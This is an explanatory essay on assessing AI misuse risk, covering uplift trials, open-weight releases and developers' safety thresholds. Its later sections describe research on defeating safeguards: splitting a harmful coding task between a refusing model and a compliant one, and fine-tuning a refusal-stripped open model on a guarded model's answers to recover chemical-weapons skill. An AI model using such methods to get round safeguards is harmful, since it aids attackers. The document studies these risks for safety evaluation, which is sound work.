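# Judging an AI model's risk by one user's abilities or by what all downstream actors could do with it

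## The release decision and the two ways of judging it

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to a user's input. After training a model, a developer has to decide whether to let other people use it, and on what terms. Part of that decision is judging whether the model could help someone misuse it, for example to break into a hospital's computers or make a chemical weapon.

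Developers and researchers judge an AI model's risk in two ways. In actor-relative assessment, they consider what a specified kind of user, such as a person with no training in biology, could do with the model. In ecosystem-wide assessment, they consider how releasing the model changes what all actors together could do, given every other model, tool and dataset they can reach. The two assessments often agree, but they differ when someone more capable than the tested user gets the model, or when a release changes little because equally capable models are already available.

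### How a model reaches its users

Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software connect to the model. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can apply safeguards against misuse. It can train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous questions and answers), watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and close those that misuse the model. If someone gets around these safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

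An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable ones are now Chinese, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Some need specialized hardware, while others fit on a personal device. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several good reasons to publish weights: users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire, and some safety research needs the weights.

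Most safeguards, though, don't travel with the weights, because monitoring, classifiers and account bans depend on control over access. Refusal training does, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily, and when the institute tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, safeguards barely hindered it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek accounts for this in its risk policy of December 3, 2026, which treats hosted service and published weights as separate channels and requires any model meant for open release to be tested without the service's guardrails, as the news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). By the next day the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

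Publishing weights also cannot be undone, because people copy the file to private machines and pass it on. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months after release, the developer of a hosted model can disable the ability or shut down the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people. So whoever publishes weights has to judge, on the day of release, everything that people will do with them for years, including with tools that do not exist yet.

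Some companies offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers train an existing model further on new data or tasks using the company's servers, without receiving the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service and also publishes open-weight models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places the misuse risk of hosted fine-tuning above that of an ordinary API but below that of open weights, because the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. The company proposes to release models in stages and to widen access only when the evidence from one stage supports moving to the next.

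### Uplift: one kind of person, with and without the model

The central quantity in actor-relative assessment is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when a model is added to the resources they already have:

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

P stands for probability, and the baseline is the situation without the model. Both probabilities must refer to the same stated actor. In an invented example, 100 computer science students with web search try to break into a simulated company network, and 10 succeed. Another 100 equally able students have web search and the new model, and 14 succeed. The uplift is 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04, or four percentage points.

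That number applies only to those students and that baseline. A professional intruder who succeeds 95% of the time without help can gain at most five percentage points. If the students in the comparison group had used an older model that already raised their success rate to 13%, the new one would have added only one point.

Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines *efficacy uplift* as the expected probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the expected probability at baseline, which for the students comes to 1.4. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that raises one group's chance of success from 1% to 3% triples it but adds only two percentage points, while a model that raises another group's chance from 50% to 60% multiplies it by only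 1.2 but adds ten points. The difference is more useful for counting additional successful attacks, since it gives the extra successes per attempt.

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out what level of danger would stop or restrict a release, rely heavily on uplift. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that the frameworks largely require the same evidence from a study. It must show that the model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, that this help enables them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and that the gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Thresholds for hacking may specify a different kind of user. One company's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concerns a "moderately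 skilled actor", roughly someone with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber operations.

Baselines also vary, though less visibly. Under that company's threshold, help counts only if it goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which now include strong open-weight models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers with little or no AI as its baseline. The same model could therefore show a large uplift against the second baseline and almost none against the first.

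### The ecosystem-wide question

The wider question is how releasing the model would change what all downstream actors together can do, given everything else they can already get. A downstream actor is anyone who uses, modifies, combines or redistributes a model after its developer has released it. This includes defenders as well as attackers.

In the invented case, the trial tested students. After an open release, an experienced engineer might strip out the refusals and publish the result as a derivative model, a modified copy for others to use. A hobbyist might then wrap that copy in a program that anyone can install. A student who downloads the program benefits from the engineer's skill and the hobbyist's work, and no trial that tested students, engineers and hobbyists separately would have measured what this student can do.

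Participants in a trial also have fewer resources than people outside it. They have what the organizers give them, typically one model, a web browser and a limited number of hours. People outside the trial can use other models, private data and paid software, and they can work together. They can also wait for better tools to be released and combine them with what they already have.

The ecosystem-wide answer can be the less alarming one. If a rival model just as good at hacking is already free to download, releasing a second may change very little, even though students do four points better with it than with web search. Defenders may also gain more than attackers, by finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploits them. Thinking Machines considers the net effect of open weights on security uncertain, partly because the same ability that patches one system can speed up attacks on many unpatched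 ones.

### Marginal risk and total risk

People often confuse the choice between the two framings with the choice between marginal and total risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline, and total risk is all the risk that exists after the release. Evaluators can use either measure with either framing, as the hypothetical break-ins show.

| | Marginal risk | Total risk |
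|---|---|---|
| **Actor-relative** | How much likelier is a student to break into the network with the model than with web search alone? (4 points) | How likely is a student with the model to break in? (14%) |
| **Ecosystem-wide** | How many more networks will all attackers break into this year if the developer publishes the weights than if it does not? | How many networks will all attackers break into this year once the weights are out? |

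Thinking Machines judged its open-weight model, Inkling, mainly by ecosystem-wide marginal risk when it released the model. Its main question was whether the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed, and it concluded that they probably would not. Besides raw ability, it considered whether Inkling might make a harmful capability easier to use, for example by being simpler to customize or by working with images and sound.

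In a report on Chinese AI, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues for judging total risk "in absolute terms", by what the systems can do and not only by how far they trail the leaders. Under a marginal test, each developer that adds little to a dangerous situation passes, even though the total risk may keep rising.

A single policy can use both measures. DeepSeek's policy, as described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), uses a relative test to sort models into tiers, comparing them with the strongest open-weight models and with the most advanced models that companies keep under controlled access. For models in the top tier, it also limits total risk by requiring a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and a set of red lines. There is a separate dispute over what a release rule should compare a model with.

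### Where use departs from the test

A developer tests a model in a particular state and setting. Downstream actors depart from it by three main routes.

Downstream actors can combine several outputs, models or data releases, each acceptable alone, into a result that none of them gives alone. This is called composition. The standard small example is a fraudulent email. A model writes a message about an urgent deadline with a link to click, which is an ordinary office email. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never had access to.

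Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and it can also add skill in a narrow field. Testing the original model with its refusals switched off would reveal only abilities it already had. To account for removed refusals, Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and these gave no new uplift on the company's weapons and hacking tests. That is useful evidence about Inkling without its refusals, but it doesn't show what someone with specialist data could train the model to do.

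Downstream actors can also add a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. With one, a model that could only advise on an intrusion can start carrying it out. How well the model does depends partly on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the most it can do. Evaluators rarely do all they could. AISI, which runs models through long simulated network attacks, acknowledges that it probably underestimates the open-weight models somewhat, because it did not try specific optimizations that might have improved their scores. People with a strong motive and plenty of time may well try them.

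### The case for each view

A great advantage of actor-relative assessment is that it is feasible. Before release, a developer can recruit two groups, give one of them the model, and compare the results. An outside body can repeat the test. The finding concerns one product from one company, so it is clear who must act on it. According to a summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supporters of governing AI through its models also argue that measures taken at training and release can reduce the risks of many downstream uses at once.

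An ecosystem-wide estimate depends on guesses about who will use a model and what they will combine it with, because no trial can include everyone. A competitor's release a month later can make the estimate obsolete. Thinking Machines asks both "Is the model safe?" and "Is the ecosystem ready?", but it has not yet settled on a way to measure ecosystem readiness.

The argument for the wider view is that harm happens where a model is used, not in the test. Engineers in older fields take this for granted. They judge a self-driving car against road layouts, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this approach "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models has mostly been "upstream", concerned with the model apart from any particular use. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses Hurricane Katrina to make the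 same point. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but this did not repair the weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

In AI, the view goes back largely to *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone, because whether a request is harmful depends on what the user will do with the answer, and a user with bad intentions can hide that from the model. In their example, a model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never helped with a fraudulent one. It would also have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist, since most of the questions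 such a person would ask are ordinary biology questions. To produce disinformation, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterward.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defenses against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses in the case of fraud, belong outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. They also argue that testing should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and that developers should assess marginal risk separately for each type of misuse. Using a framework they developed with a larger group, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The judgment on software flaws has held up poorly. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April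 2026 that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. But the argument about missing information does not depend on that judgment and still stands.

The argument that safety is not a model property has limits, which its proponents admit. Some outputs, above all child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train the model to refuse to produce them. In reply, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) went further in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that it takes skill to work out which. This seems right, and it fits an uplift trial fairly well, since such a trial specifies a person, a task and a baseline as well as a model. But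 the trial leaves out the other people who could use the model and the other resources they could combine with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that assigning responsibility becomes "extremely messy" if safety is not a property of models. If it were, they write, a company could be held liable when its model failed a safety guarantee and not otherwise. They would start by requiring everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, but this would be hard to enforce against a person running a downloaded copy at home.

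## How uplift tests choose whose abilities count

Researchers cannot study real attackers, so they measure uplift with law-abiding stand-ins. They first choose a threat actor, the kind of person whose misuse worries them. They then recruit stand-ins, give the model to some of them, and set everyone the same task and deadline. Finally, they score the work and infer from the difference between the groups how much risk the model adds.

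*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. It tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, help beginners acquire laboratory skills that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The table gives the trial's choice at each step and the assumption needed for the result to bear on real misuse.

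| Step | Choice in the trial | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an actor | A novice who works alone | People who would misuse the model are like this |
| Recruit stand-ins | 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Paid volunteers learn and persist about as well as someone with a harmful aim |
| Assign them to groups | At random: 77 with the internet and leading models, 76 with the internet but no AI tools | An attacker without these models would use an internet without AI |
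| Set a task and time limit | Five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus; 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Success at the substitute task predicts success at the harmful one, and eight weeks is long enough |
| Score the result | Staff who did not know who had the models checked the work; the main measure was finishing three core tasks | Getting partway matters much less than finishing |
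| Infer risk | Compare the two groups' success rates | The average recruit resembles the people who matter |

The assumption about the comparison group has become outdated fastest. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so Hong and colleagues had to block those answers. Their comparison therefore measures what AI as a whole has added, rather than what one new model adds. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic similarly measured uplift against the tools available in 2023.

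### The actors that safety frameworks specify

Developers choose threat actors largely by expert judgment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, staff and outside experts start with either a possible catastrophe or a model capability, then work out which actors could use such a capability to cause such a catastrophe. They typically pair less skilled actors with known chemical weapons and highly skilled actors with new biological weapons. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what they connect it to. They add that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

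Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 restates the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons and "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons and a "well-resourced team". A model crosses it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In an earlier version of the policy, the test was whether a model could bring people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". The threshold for new weapons has changed again since, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update.

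*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, meaning help beyond what the novices could have managed without the model. The phrase it quotes from Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, "high impact cyber attacks", specifies a harm but no attacker. Meta's example of a dangerous capability, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which describes the model rather than its user.

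These definitions matter because the same model can meet one threshold and not another. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross CB-2. Anthropic also finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, so it applies the protections as a precaution. Its human trials have not resolved this uncertainty. The people who might get the model can also differ from those in the definition. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic estimated that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

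### Novices in the laboratory and on screen

The first trials found little benefit from using a model. Vaccaro and colleagues list a 2024 OpenAI study in which 100 people did research tasks related to creating a biological threat. Those with the model scored 15% higher than those without. In a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, 15 teams planned attacks, and those with a model scored 6% lower than those without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

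In the trial by Hong and colleagues, too, novices with access to the models were no more likely to finish. Four of the 77 people with access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a measured uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as consistent with access cutting novices' success rate by three quarters as with access multiplying it by two and a half.

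The models seemed to help people make partial progress. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had made it that far. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that LLMs multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

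The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing).

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a very different result when the tasks were done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between having LLMs and having only the web. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one longer coding task each, with or without LLMs. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but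 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87); accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The researchers had scores from experts without LLMs on four of the tests, and novices with LLMs did better than those experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Both groups of researchers used mid-2025 models from the same three companies, so newer models cannot explain the gap. The choice between odds and rates cannot explain it either, because a factor of 3.4 is still above 2.62, the top of the laboratory trial's range.

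Differences between the on-screen and laboratory tasks explain more of the gap in results. An on-screen question can be answered with text, which an LLM can write and a participant can paste in. Keeping cells alive takes practiced manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Novices also had trouble telling when a model was wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but they did not request the right ones more often.

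Scoring widens the gap further. Suppose finishing takes three independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance at each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, which gives about five successes among 76 people. If a model raises the chance at every step to 45%, the total rises to 9.1%, or about seven successes. That difference is too small to detect in a trial of that size, even though the model helped at every step. A test that scores each question separately would detect the same help much more easily.

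The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a complete beginner could do. The on-screen study may be more informative about a trained technician who has the manual skills but lacks specialist knowledge. Even on screen, the advantage of using an LLM depended on what other resources people had. When Zhang and colleagues gave every human participant in a virus design challenge the key published paper, the advantage disappeared. People without LLMs scored 0.582, and people with them scored 0.534.

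### What an average leaves out

Average uplift can be small because a model helps everyone slightly or because it helps a few people a great deal. Suppose that 95 of 100 recruits gain nothing while the other five go from a 20% chance of success to 80%, so the average uplift is three percentage points. A developer who saw only that average would miss that the model had quadrupled some people's chances, and those people may be the ones most likely to attempt something difficult.

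Hong and colleagues looked for such people. Reasoning ability, earlier biology experience and earlier use of LLMs made no detectable difference to how much the models helped. But only one of the five tasks had enough successes for this analysis, so the result is weak evidence that no such group exists.

The trial's rules also kept participants from getting help that an attacker could get. They blocked email and messaging, so nobody could work with a friend or hire someone. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and the trial ended after eight weeks regardless of how close anyone was to finishing. The group with models had generally gone further by then, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect. Participants also received newer models partway through, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and several generations have followed since the trial ended in August 2025.

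Elicitation is a harder problem, because a user study measures both the model and the user's skill with it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, LLMs working alone scored 0.492 on a molecular biology test, while novices using LLMs scored 0.253. Many of the novices would have scored higher by copying the LLM's answer. Most tried to check the LLMs' answers, and about half were unsure what to make of conflicting answers from different LLMs. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to one. The heaviest LLM users did no better at growing cells than the lightest.

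A low score may therefore reflect the participants' limits more than the model's. Those limits can disappear without any change to the model if people get more practice or someone builds an interface that supplies the right questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk or of what people could do with additional tools.

Some errors run in the opposite direction. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials that a real attacker would first have to acquire, and their models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues did study people who faced ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of those with LLMs showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

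### Recruiting experts and pushing the model harder

Developers can reply that they don't have to test weak users. They can recruit experts, remove the model's refusals and put an experienced LLM user on each team. Anthropic has done all of this in 2026, mostly with versions of its models trained without safeguards.

In the trial for Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who had the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat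 an average below 1.8 as notable.

This trial also included five runs in which the model worked alone in a scaffold, which gives a direct check on elicitation. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used the model. Unlike the novices on the molecular biology test, the biologists were getting roughly as much out of the model as it could produce alone. The samples are too small for finer comparisons. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, so the newer Opus 4.6 appeared to help less, but Anthropic cautions that the groups had different numbers of days to use their 16 hours.

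This trial tested biologists with doctorates, but the CB-1 threshold concerns people with undergraduate training. If the biologists cannot write a working protocol with the model's help, people with less training probably can't either. But those people could still improve more than the biologists did, because they start from a lower baseline.

In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced LLM user, who developed scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group. It also found that the model helped users more when they had more expertise and were better at getting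 useful answers from it, so results for novices may not apply to experts.

Anthropic also ran a benign exercise to test whether the model could replace scarce specialists. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an LLM expert, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defense against a fictional engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no pair worked without the model to test that estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five pairs and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. With so few pairs, one or two strong participants can determine which group does better.

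Expert ratings vary as well. In September, two chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A third rated it zero on the same scale, meaning it provided nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

Recruiting stronger users closes some gaps by bringing in skill, teamwork and practice with LLMs. Testing versions without safeguards shows roughly what someone could do after getting past a hosted model's refusals. The developer of a hosted model can also match the test to the people who will have access. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and hacking safeguards, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

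A trial still limits experts' time and their access to rival models and later tools, and developers do not usually give them weights fine-tuned for the purpose. Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Because expert teams are expensive and scarce, the groups are tiny or, as in the crop exercise, there is no comparison group.

It is also unclear what result would change a developer's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports a larger exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic does not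 state what score would have put it over. He also doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance. The objection is fair, because a developer that has not fixed a score beforehand can easily accept each modest improvement.

### Uplift as a core safety metric

Vaccaro and colleagues argue in a position paper that developers should routinely measure uplift on harmful tasks and treat it as a core metric of AI safety. Current tests mostly check whether a model produces dangerous content, without checking whether anybody could use that content. The proposed measure, U, is the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it.

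By this measure, the laboratory trial's main result is 0.79 and the on-screen result is about 3.4. Vaccaro and colleagues also want every study to test the model working alone, which few do. Dividing the score of people using the model by the higher of two scores, people alone or the model alone, shows whether the combination does better than either. For the molecular biology test, this ratio is 0.253 ÷ 0.492, or about 0.5, a sign of weak elicitation. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to vary training, scaffolds, fine-tuning and practice where possible, instead of testing one kind of user under one set of conditions.

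Their statistical advice reverses the usual priorities because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A study should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. Researchers who want to call a model safe should show that its effect is below a limit set in advance, since "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was small. Hong and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a doubling, but the top of its interval, 2.62, rules out a fivefold gain for the average novice. A limit of five may be too high, though, since even doubling the number of people who could start a pandemic would be bad enough to matter.

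The ratio itself is less convincing. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this can easily happen by chance. If 6.6% of unassisted novices can finish, as in the laboratory trial, a comparison group of ten will have no successes about half the time, and one success in the other group would then make U infinite. Small trials give unstable ratios even when both groups have some successes. According to the review in the position paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a significant uplift of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial on planning how to acquire bioweapons and an uplift of 1.5 in another, which was not significant.

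Trials with people take months, and new models come out faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on automated tests, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. There is little data to fit the formula to yet, because their review lists nine trials of harmful tasks and only five of them yield an uplift ratio. The laboratory trial also gives a reason to doubt the method, since its organizers chose models that scored well on biology tests, and those models did not help novices finish the work.

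## What happens when outputs of several models are combined

An uplift trial tests how much a model helps a person, but people can also combine models. Suppose a company's best model can write almost any program but refuses harmful requests, while a free open-weight model never refuses but makes too many mistakes to be dangerous. A test of either model alone would show little risk. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested such pairs and found that some produced harmful results far more often than either model did alone.

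### A threat model with more than one model in it

Jones and colleagues start with a formal threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker has and wants. The attacker has a set of models, M, and a test, r, which returns 1 if an output meets the harmful aim and 0 if it does not. The attacker also keeps a transcript, τ, of every model used so far, every query sent and every output received. At turn n, the attacker's strategy, a, takes all of this and chooses the next query, xₙ, and the model to send it to, mₙ:

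a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The chosen model returns an output, oₙ. If r(oₙ) = 1, the attacker has succeeded. If not, the attacker takes another turn, up to a limit of N turns.

When M contains only one model, this describes an ordinary misuse test. A second model matters only if it can do something the first cannot or will not. In most of the pairs Jones and colleagues tested, one model was capable but refused harmful requests, while the other complied with them but was weak. The attacker gives the hard but harmless part of the task to the capable model and the easy but harmful part to the weak one. The capable model never produces anything its developer would object to, so even perfect refusal training would not prevent the attack.

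The result is meaningful only if the attacker's own abilities are limited. Someone who can already write the harmful output could ask any model to copy it out, and the test would return 1. Every model would then count as open to misuse, even though none had helped. Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which the limit is realistic. In the first, the attacker wants to automate the work, and so must choose a strategy in advance and cannot step in to correct mistakes. In the second, a model is better at the task than any human. Their experiments mostly concern automation, so they measure what a fixed sequence of queries achieves. A skilled programmer who could do the easy harmful part by hand would not need the second model.

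### The code experiment

In the main experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw, the kind someone might slip into a shared software project and exploit later. The researchers made 300 examples from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. They paired three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 with five open-weight models.

Each model also worked alone under two conditions. In one, it received the whole task in a single request. In the other, it received the task in parts, as the pairs did. The second control matters because splitting a task might be enough to get past a model's refusals, even without a second model.

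Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, scored 0% under both conditions because it almost always refused. The table shows how the open-weight models performed alone and when paired with Claude 3 Opus.

| Open-weight model | Alone, one request | Alone, task in parts | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain over its better result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
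| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

The best-known result is for Llama 2 70B, which rose from at most 3.3% to about 43%. The standard error is about three points, so chance cannot explain that increase, but it could explain Mixtral's six-point gain. When Mixtral was combined with the smallest Claude model instead, it did one point worse than alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as either model improves. That holds only roughly in these results, since Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B with every model it was combined with.

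Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each program did its job and contained the flaw. No security expert checked the programs, because reviewing all 12,000 would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without AI help. Jones and colleagues argue that errors in judging can't explain a jump as large as 3% to 43%. The rate probably did rise, but GPT-4 may have overrated the pairs' programs, which started from a stronger model's polished code.

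Their image experiment helps here because the researchers labeled sexually explicit images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which models had made them. For scenes in unrealistic settings, a pair of image models succeeded 30% of the time, compared with at most 2% for either model alone. In a test with 130 hacking tasks, where GPT-4 again did the scoring, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time, about twice the 10.8% that the better of the two models achieved alone.

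These models are now old (Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Claude 3 in early 2024), and current open-weight models can write a program of this difficulty without help. Pairing them with a capable model would add little on such a task, much as it added little to Mixtral, although the total risk would be higher because one freely available model could do everything. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current pairs, but the argument behind them still applies to any task that the best guarded model can do and the best unguarded one cannot.

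### Training an open model on a guarded model's answers

The attacker in these experiments needs both models at the moment of misuse, so the provider of the hosted model could still cut off access. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, studied a method that requires the guarded model only to produce training data. They collected its answers to harmless questions and fine-tuned an open-weight model on them, after which an attacker no longer needs the guarded model. The study isolates what the guarded model's answers contribute to such training.

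The researchers tested the result on eight written tasks about making and handling chemical weapons. Their main open model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that someone had already altered to never refuse. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers removed material that looked useful for weapons so any gain would come from harmless content.

They report the gain as *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

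PGR = (score of the trained model − score of the original open model) ÷ (score of the strong model − score of the original open model)

The strong model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals bypassed. In an invented example, the original open model scores 2 out of 8, the strong model 6, and the trained model 3.6. The PGR is (3.6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 40%. Because the PGR is a share of the gap between two models, it does not measure anyone's chance of success. If the two models had scored 5.8 and 6, a gain of only 0.1 would give a PGR of 50%.

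Averaged over the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four open models, recovered 24.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained the same models on chemistry textbooks and on the open models' own answers, using broadly similar amounts of text. Neither helped much, and sometimes the models got worse. Most of the improvement therefore came from the stronger model's answers rather than from extra training itself.

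An AI model graded each answer by comparing it, step by step, with reference answers. To check the grader, chemical weapons experts judged 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks, and the grader's choice matched theirs 88% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts 72% of the time, so the researchers controlled for length in their main comparisons. They also planted realistic mistakes in good answers, and the grader marked the answer down for only about half of them. An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught about a tenth.

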